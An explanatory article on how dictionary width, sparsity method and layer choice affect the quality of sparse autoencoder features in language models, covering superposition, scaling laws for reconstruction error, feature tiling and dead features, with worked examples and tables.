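# How dictionary width and layer depth affect feature quality in sparse autoencoders

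## Sparse autoencoders, their width and the layers they read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the vector that the language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept a person could recognise, such as Arabic text, citations in scientific papers or the Golden Gate Bridge.

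Autoencoders have long been used for compression, with a hidden layer narrower than the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has a hidden layer much wider than the input, and a rule keeps nearly all of that layer at zero on any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) justify this design in *Position* by noting that all the text on the internet spans a great many concepts, but a single sentence contains few. In large comparisons, simpler methods did better at detecting or steering concepts that researchers had already named. Peng and colleagues argue that the advantage of SAEs is in listing concepts that nobody named beforehand. If they are right, an SAE should be judged by the list it produces, and even a very wide dictionary is poor if it is full of entries that never activate or that activate for no discernible reason.

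### Where in the model an SAE reads

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, through a wide row of units called neurons. *MoRFI* (2026), a paper on SAE features, gives one layer's update of a token's vector h in two steps:

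b = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = b + MLP(Norm(b))

Norm rescales the vector before each part uses it. Both parts add their output to what was already there, so h is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer writes into it until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written to it.

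Researchers usually train SAEs at three sites in a layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all three sites in every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. A residual-stream SAE reads the residual stream after the MLP has added its output, while an MLP-output SAE reads only that output. An attention-output SAE reads the joined outputs of the layer's parallel attention heads, just before a final linear map projects them into the residual stream.

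Researchers disagree about which site within a layer to read. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, read the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream is narrower than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they hoped that reading it would ease the problem of concepts spread over several layers. They picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets only the attention and MLP outputs, because the residual stream mixes information from every earlier part of the model. Both arguments are reasonable, so a result for "layer 12" is hard to interpret without knowing which site was read.

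### Superposition

Researchers use SAEs because most neurons in language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed what is now the standard explanation. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, others look faintly present too. Interference is limited when concepts are rare, because they seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals.

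Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions if each property is usually absent. They trained a tiny network to pass five input properties, of unequal importance, through two dimensions and recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

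*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example, in which a single number stores two concepts. The first concept adds +1 when present and the second adds −1. A decoder that takes the positive part for one concept and the negative part for the other makes mistakes only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently with probability p, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. A purely linear decoder recovers at most 50%, however rare the concepts are. This difference is one reason to expect an SAE to need a nonlinearity.

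Superposition is also why the dictionary is wide. Classical methods such as principal component analysis return at most d directions for a d-dimensional activation, which is too few to give each concept its own. An SAE can have as many directions as the available compute allows.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, and Shi and colleagues stress that it is not a count of the concepts in the model. Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction each; language models, for example, appear to place the days of the week on a circle in a plane.

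### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for an activation of d numbers and n for the dictionary width. The baseline SAE in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. Each of the n rows of the matrix W_enc produces a score for one feature, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result z holds one number per feature, and a feature activates on a token when its number is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each of the n columns of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's number. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets.

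Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the numbers in z, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. A sparsity penalty of some kind is necessary because, with enough features active at once, reconstruction becomes trivial and explains nothing. An SAE can halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every number in z and doubling the length of every column of W_dec. To prevent this, many SAEs hold the columns at length one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each feature's penalty by the length of its column.

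### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

An L1 penalty increases with the size of the values in z as well as with the number of active features. Training can always reduce the penalty by making every active value slightly too small, a bias known as shrinkage. The researcher also cannot directly set how many features activate, and has to search for a λ that gives roughly the desired number.

ReLU adds a difficulty of its own, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a toy case. A feature's score is often slightly above zero even when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the feature's offset removes them but also reduces the true positives by the same amount, making them too small.

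A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest encoder scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. It drops the L1 penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone, which avoids the shrinkage the penalty causes. In tests by Gao and colleagues, TopK reconstructed better than ReLU at the same sparsity, and its lead increased with dictionary width. However, every token gets exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a technical term, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. A variant called BatchTopK selects the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so only the average number of features per token is fixed.

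JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ. A score above θ passes unchanged and a score below it becomes zero, so weak false positives vanish while strong scores keep their full size, and the number of active features can differ from token to token. The penalty now counts active features directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z. The catch is that a count moves in jumps. A tiny change in θ usually changes nothing, so ordinary gradient training gets no signal about which way to move it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by estimating how the average loss over many tokens would change, using the scores that happen to fall in a narrow window around θ.

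They compared the designs on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs of about 131,000 features at three layers and all three sites. JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity and often slightly better, which they call a mild improvement. Human raters found the features of both about equally interpretable, so better reconstruction did not bring clearer features, at least across these designs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) then used JumpReLU for an open collection of SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

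### Width, sparsity and error

Dictionary width n is the total number of features, used or not. The expansion factor is n divided by d, the dimension of the activations the SAE reads. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) has 65,536 features for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, an expansion factor of 16. The SAEs of McDougall and colleagues have between about 16,000 and a million features. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4 activations, and the largest from Templeton and colleagues has 34 million.

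L0 is the average number of features active on one token; in a TopK SAE it equals k. It stays small even when the dictionary is very large. Templeton and colleagues report an L0 below 300 for all three of their SAEs, so in the largest one, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on an average token.

Reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖², where x is an activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Researchers usually divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

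To test whether the missing part matters to the model, researchers replace the activation with x̂ at the chosen site, run the later layers on the result, and measure how much the next-token prediction loss rises. This rise does not always track the variance figure, because squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and that variation may have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE with 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction, even though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

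McDougall and colleagues found that splicing in residual-stream SAEs raises the loss more than splicing in MLP-output or attention-output SAEs, although the unexplained variance is about the same at all three sites. A likely reason is that a residual-stream splice replaces everything the model has computed for that token so far, not just one layer's contribution as an MLP-output splice does.

When reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE replaced GPT-4's original activations, they recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to setting the activations to zero. This is a weak baseline because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well against it. Gao and colleagues prefer a comparison based on training compute, by which GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

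Low reconstruction error does not prove that an SAE's features are good. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could keep a separate feature for every possible activation. Such an SAE would have a worthless dictionary despite having zero error.

### A worked example

Suppose a TopK SAE with four features and k = 1 reads a two-dimensional activation, x = (1, 2), so its expansion factor is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that the offsets are zero and each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction. A feature's score is then the dot product of its direction with x.

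| Feature | Direction | Score on x | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0 |

Feature 3 activates, and the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves an error of (−0.32, 0.24). The error's squared length is 0.16, or 3.2% of the squared length of x. A narrower dictionary with only features 1 and 2 would have used feature 2 and left a squared error of 1.

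Small changes to the set-up reproduce the faults described above. Applying an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 to feature 3 causes shrinkage. The total loss is then lowest when the feature's value is 2.0 instead of 2.2, and the squared error rises to 0.20. Raising k to 2 instead, with the weights unchanged, makes features 2 and 3 both activate. Their directions overlap, so the reconstruction includes much of x twice. It overshoots to (1.32, 3.76), and the squared error rises to 3.2. Gao and colleagues found similar behaviour in real TopK SAEs, where using slightly more features than in training still helped, but going well beyond the trained k made reconstruction substantially worse.

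If both coordinates of every activation in the data were positive, feature 2 would always outscore feature 4, so feature 4 would never activate. A feature that stays at zero on a large sample of tokens, commonly 10 million, is called dead. Feature 4 would still count towards the width of four, and the reconstruction error would not reveal that it was dead. Feature 3 does activate, but the arithmetic does not show whether it stands for anything a person could name. For a real SAE, we therefore need to know how many features are alive, how many of those are good by a trustworthy test, and how both numbers change with the width of the dictionary and the layer it reads.

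## Why a wider dictionary finds more concepts

A wider SAE usually has features for more concepts, and the concepts it adds tend to be rarer. The best evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who compared their three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. For example, the two wider SAEs have a group of features for earthquakes, while the narrowest seems to have nothing similar. A wider SAE also splits some broad features into narrower ones, so not every extra feature brings a new concept. Even so, coverage grew regularly enough with width that a concept's frequency in text is a good predictor of whether it has a feature.

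### Concept frequency and coverage

Templeton and colleagues tested whether an SAE had a feature for a given concept by running Sonnet on a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They took the five features with the highest values on the last token and had Sonnet write an explanation of what activated each one. A human rater then decided whether any explanation specifically identified the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one about those physicists, "especially" Feynman, just passed.

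Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in its widest dictionary, the 34-million-feature SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may undercount, since a borough's feature could rank below the top five or have a poor explanation. The reconstruction may also preserve a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

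They then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a feature, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that vary widely in frequency and have one-word names with few other common meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text resembling the SAE's training data for its name with a space on either side. This overcounts some concepts, such as the element lead.

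Elements that the text mentions often almost always had features, and elements that it mentions rarely or never did not. The frequency at which features began to appear was similar in all four categories. For each SAE, a concept became more than 50% likely to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of alive features)

The threshold depends on the number of alive features rather than the total width. About 12 million features were alive in the 34-million-feature SAE, and its threshold was a little below one occurrence per 12 million tokens. That SAE is 32 times as wide as the narrowest one but has only about 12 times as many alive features, and its threshold is roughly one-twelfth as high. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive features, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

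This regularity rests on only three SAEs at one layer of one model. The concepts were all names of concrete things, and the frequency of a concept like sarcasm can't be measured by counting a single word. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Sonnet's, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Sonnet's is what matters. Sonnet itself may also represent a rare element too weakly for any SAE to find.

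### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than the threshold for the 34-million-feature SAE. By the rule above, an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive features before it was likely to have a feature for the concept. If the same share of features stayed alive as in the 34-million-feature SAE, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion features in total.

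Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so an encoder and decoder for a billion features would need about 8 trillion parameters, or a thousand times as many as the language model has.

The SAE must also see the concept often enough to learn it. If that takes 1,000 occurrences, training needs a trillion tokens. Templeton and colleagues argue more generally that if every feature needs a fixed number of examples, the data required to learn N features grows in proportion to N. The compute for training an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of tokens, so under this assumption it grows with N². Finding concepts half as frequent would take four times as much compute. They think it quite likely that their SAEs are orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet. They expect that finding every feature at every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet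 did.

### Zipf's law and the order of learning

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold rule is connected to Zipf's law, the observation that in many collections, including the words of a language, the nth most common item is about 1/n times as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law, the millionth most common concept is ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If an SAE also learns concepts in order of frequency, then one with N alive features learns the N most common concepts, and the rarest of these has a frequency of some constant divided by N. This would explain why the threshold falls as 1/N, but not why the constant is close to one.

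Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a reason why an SAE would learn the most common concepts first. In the simplest version of their model, each concept is either present or absent, and concept i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens. Each time a concept appears, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no feature, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving concept i a feature therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so an SAE with N features minimizes its loss by assigning them to the N most common concepts.

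Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

where α is a positive number. A small α gives something slightly steeper than Zipf's law. The loss that further features could still remove then falls as N^−α. This is slow even though every feature in the model finds a new concept. If α were 0.2, an SAE ten times as wide would remove only 37% of that remaining loss, because the concepts it adds are rare and seldom affect the average.

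### How reconstruction error falls with width

Real SAEs follow a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths n and sparsities k on GPT-4 activations until the error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the fraction of variance unexplained. For a fixed k, the first term is a power law in the width n, proportional to n^−a with a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k. The second term, which Gao and colleagues call the irreducible loss, does not depend on n.

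The formula gives the following errors, with rounding, for three widths and two sparsities:

| Width n | k | Part that shrinks with width | Part that does not | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2,097,152 | 32 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 2,097,152 | 128 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 16,777,216 | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

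The rows for 16.8 million features are extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train an SAE that wide to convergence. Halving the part of the error that shrinks with width takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide at k = 32 but about 23 times as wide at k = 128, so extra width helps more when more features can be active at once. The formula holds only while k is far below the dimension of the activations.

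An SAE width that works for a small language model may be too narrow for a larger one. With k fixed, Gao and colleagues needed wider SAEs to reach the same error on larger models from the GPT-4 family, and on these models the error also fell more slowly as width increased.

### Less training data for each feature

The number of training tokens an SAE needs before its error stops improving grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of features. An SAE on GPT-4 that is 16 times as wide therefore needs about 6 times as many tokens (16^0.65). Each token still activates k features, so the average feature is active on only about 38% as many training tokens as in the narrower SAE. For an SAE 1,000 times as wide, this falls to about 9%. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must eventually break, because the data available to each feature would otherwise approach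 zero.

Average error may level off before the SAE has learned its rarest concepts, because those concepts hardly affect the average. Training to convergence may therefore stop too early for them. This would explain why the trend seems to contradict the argument that data must grow in proportion to the number of features. When width rises 16-fold, the concepts at the new threshold are 16 times rarer, so 6 times the data contains only 38% as many examples of each as the narrower SAE had for concepts at its threshold.

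Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times. They tracked how well the best single feature predicted the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. Although these tasks involve fairly common concepts, features that did well on them started to develop only after about 10 billion tokens. A wide SAE with too little training may therefore lack features for concepts that its dictionary has room for.

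### Error that extra width does not remove

Gao and colleagues did not initially expect an irreducible term, because a wide enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They included one because it made the formula fit much better. "Irreducible" therefore describes a trend over the widths they trained, not a proven limit.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tentatively suggests that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that extra width helps least with the least structured ones. For SAEs trained on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell with dictionary width n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of a similar dimension. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times the width on GPT-2 small and more than 30 million times on noise.

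Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector x − x̂ mainly by using a linear map to predict it from the activation x. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, the part of x along that direction ends up in the error. That part is a linear function of x, so a linear map should be able to predict the error left by missing concepts.

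The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and often about half. The predictable share was smaller in wider SAEs, as one would expect if they had found some of the missing concepts. Engels and colleagues call the unpredictable remainder nonlinear error. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, it stayed at a roughly constant fraction of the activations' variance as width increased at fixed L0, but it fell when more features were allowed to be active.

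Further tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered concepts than the rest of the error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, and the SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable features. They also found that wider SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as narrower ones. The nonlinear error still affects the language model, since each part of the error raised the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. The claim that the nonlinear part would stay constant in far wider SAEs is an extrapolation.

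More recent work connects the floor to the shape of the activations. Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a simpler version, without the floor, to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The exponent that measures the benefit of width was high at the first layers, dipped in the middle, peaked about five-sixths of the way through and fell again at the end. The peak was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value, so the original law may describe a depth where extra width helps more than usual.

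Zaher and colleagues explain the variation by two properties of the surface on which a layer's activations roughly lie. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally, and its curvature is how sharply it bends. A combination of k features always lies in a flat space of at most k dimensions. Approximating a curved surface with a flat patch leaves an error that grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from the point where they touch.

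Across the layers of Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent. But curvature and intrinsic dimension are strongly correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces in which the two varied independently. For surfaces of seven or more dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, explaining 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for intrinsic dimension. SAEs reconstructed the completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

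The evidence from the language models is weaker. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at just six layers. The amount of training also differed between widths, which may explain some of the apparent effect of width.

### Spending many features on one curved concept

Curved concepts can also use up features that might otherwise represent new concepts. The days of the week, for example, appear to form a circle. Four features are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle, one for each direction along two axes, since a feature's value cannot be negative. But an SAE can also place many features around the circle, each active on a short arc, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. When they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly until there were dozens of features, even though the extra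 features added no new concept to the dictionary.

The fuller version of their model treats training as a choice of how to divide N features among concepts. Concept i gets nᵢ features, and the total loss is

Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with L(nᵢ) ∝ nᵢ^−β

The exponent β measures how quickly the benefit of adding features for the same concept shrinks. A large β means that the first few features provide nearly all of the benefit. The exponent α measures, as before, how quickly concepts become rarer down the ranking.

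If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, and tiling uses a constant share of the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, the next undiscovered concept is so rare that tiling a common one more finely reduces the loss more. The number of concepts found then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of features that find a new concept tends to zero as width grows. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE ten times as wide finds about five times as many concepts.

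A single curved concept is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common concept could be tiled and β was much smaller than α. An SAE with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts, because nearly all the other features went to the curved one. Those features would all be alive, so counting dead features would not reveal the waste.

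The model assumes that each feature is used for only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true of real SAEs.

### Whether real SAEs do this

The answer depends on the values of α and β in real language models, and nobody has measured either well. In toy experiments, β depended on the geometry. When all the points lay at the same distance from the centre of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the SAE could use at least 10,000 features before its loss levelled off. When the distance varied, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension, and tiling stopped. This distance corresponds to how strongly a concept is present, which seems to vary in real models. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against runaway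 tiling.

Their estimates of α are less convincing. They ranked the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often each one activates, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes, and concluded that α might be about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and runaway tiling impossible for any positive β. The slopes also cover only the features ranked from 100 to 10,000, and tiling would distort the ranking. They also estimated α from the rate at which language models improve with size, which gave a range of 0.07 to 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

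Heavy tiling should also produce features with nearly parallel decoder directions, because they would cover neighbouring points of the same surface. Michaud and colleagues looked for such features in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a decoder direction almost identical to another feature's, a tiny fraction of the dictionary. In the SAE they examined closely, which had about 262,000 features, these near-duplicates were all dead.

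A milder form of tiling does occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied colours, temperatures, years, days of the week and other continuous concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and asked how many features it took to reconstruct each concept. An SAE could in principle use only as many features as there are dimensions in the flat space containing the concept, but adding features continued to improve the reconstruction well beyond that number. Among the features for years, most SAEs had some that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

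Bhalla and colleagues call it dilution when a concept is spread over many partly redundant features, each covering a region of the concept. Their SAEs differed in width by only a factor of two, so the results do not show whether the number of features per concept would keep growing in a dictionary of millions of features. Real SAEs thus seem to use more features than necessary for curved concepts, but there is no good evidence yet that these features make up most of a wide dictionary.

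The coverage results for Claude 3 Sonnet don't show whether tiling is limited or runaway either. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the rarest concept with a feature falls as N^−(1+α) when tiling is limited and as N^−(1+β) when it is runaway. Templeton and colleagues found a threshold frequency that falls roughly as 1/N, which fits the limited case if α is close to zero and the runaway case if β is close to zero. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to count the distinct concepts that the alive features cover, as well as measure how rare a concept can be and still have a feature.

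## How features die, how they are counted and how they are revived

A dictionary can have far fewer alive features than its width suggests, as in the widest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Dead features use memory and computing time but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. They accumulate because a feature learns only from tokens that activate it, so one that stops activating usually cannot recover by itself. Several methods can revive dead features or keep them from dying, and one combination left only 7% dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

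### Counting dead features

Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both test for dead features on 10 million tokens. But a feature can be silent on one sample and active on a larger one. If a feature activates on a fraction p of tokens, and each token is independent of the others, its chance of staying at zero on all N tokens of a sample is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

A feature that activates once in 100 million tokens thus has a 90% chance of looking dead on 10 million:

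| True activation rate | Looks dead on 10 million tokens | On 100 million | On 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Real samples miss rare features more often than this because activations come in clusters. An article about an obscure chemical may activate the chemical's feature ten times, and then the feature doesn't activate again for a very long time. Suppose a feature activates on one token in 10 million on average, but always ten times within one document. The clusters are then 100 million tokens apart on average, so a sample of whole documents totalling 10 million tokens misses the feature about 90% of the time instead of 37%. The kind of text matters too, since a feature for Arabic will look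 dead on a sample without Arabic.

A sample of 10 million tokens also becomes less adequate for identifying dead features as dictionaries get wider. A feature at the coverage threshold of the widest Sonnet SAE, about one occurrence in 12 million tokens, has a 43% chance of looking dead in that sample. A feature at the narrowest SAE's threshold, about one in a million, would almost never look dead. Some of the "dead" features in the widest SAE may therefore just be rare.

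*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses a looser definition of dead features that includes those that activate extremely rarely, for example on less than 0.01% of tokens. It adds that the cut-off should depend on the setting. A cut-off of 0.01% can be too high for very wide SAEs. The widest SAE on Sonnet has about 12 million alive features and an L0 below 300, so its alive features activate on less than 0.003% of tokens on average. At least about three-quarters of them would count as dead under the 0.01% cut-off.

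### A cluster of nearly dead features

A feature may activate rarely because its concept is rare or because the feature does nothing useful. The first large SAE experiment on a language model, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), produced some useless features. The researchers trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Of the 4,096 features in the SAE they studied most closely, 4% were dead and another 7% formed a separate cluster with extremely low activation rates.

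These percentages come from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023), which repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found a much larger cluster. None of the SAE's 16,384 features were truly dead, but about 60% activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. The activation rates of these rare features formed a peak separate from those of the normal features. The rare features did not seem interpretable, and removing them reduced the share of the language model's loss that the SAE recovered only from 92% to 91%.

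Nearly all the features in the cluster had almost the same encoder direction. Of these features, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. On one input, 95% of them activated at once. Since the ten thousand features detect the same thing, they can't each represent a different rare concept. Their decoder directions, however, were scattered. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, developed a cluster with almost the same encoder direction. When Nanda forced the weights to stay perpendicular to that direction, a new cluster formed around another one.

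A reader commenting on the replication suggests that these features are still dying. When a useless feature activates, the L1 penalty dominates its gradient and lowers its score. All useless features would therefore drift towards similar encoder directions that almost no activation matches, while nothing would draw their decoder directions together. A feature changes only when it activates, so the process slows as activations become rarer, and going from "very rare" to "dead" could take an enormous number of steps. This fits Bricken and colleagues' remark that longer training kills more of the features in their cluster.

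The comment's account is plausible, especially for the shared encoder direction, but nobody has confirmed it, and one of Nanda's observations conflicts with it. After about 1.6 billion training tokens, the features went from firing on fewer than one token in 100,000 to mostly firing on between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000. Dying features should have fired steadily less often. Nanda also found a bug that let the decoder directions change length, which may have affected the results.

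The usual test would count almost all of these features as alive, since a feature that activates on one in 100,000 tokens activates about 100 times in 10 million. A stricter cut-off would classify them as dead, along with features for concepts that really are rare. During training, Nanda reset every feature that activated on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens, and acknowledged that this kept the SAE from learning any truly rare features.

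### Death rates at different widths

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and Templeton reported that larger SAEs have a higher share of dead features. More than half the features in a very large SAE could easily be dead, even when the researchers periodically reset the dead ones. In the three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, from smallest to largest, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead.

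A similar pattern appears in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) took pairs of images that a model had generated from the same prompt and computed how changing one word's embedding would move the first image towards the second. They then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting gradients for the word "monster", and counted a feature as used if it activated on at least one gradient.

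| SAE input | Width | Share alive or used | Number alive or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 98% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 65% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 35% | 12 million |
| Diffusion-model gradients | 2,048 | 73% | 1,497 |
| Diffusion-model gradients | 8,192 | 38% | 3,151 |
| Diffusion-model gradients | 65,536 | 14% | 9,228 |

In both cases, the share of alive features fell while their number rose. Making the dictionary 32 times as wide gave about 6 times as many used features on the diffusion model. The number grew roughly as the square root of width there and as the 0.7th power on Sonnet. Extra width still added alive features, but with diminishing returns. The widest Sonnet SAE has 29 million more features than the middle one, but only about 9 million more alive ones.

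Neither comparison isolates the effect of width. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length of their widest SAE to get the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. In their tests, the best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps, so a wider SAE trained this way sees less data per feature. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

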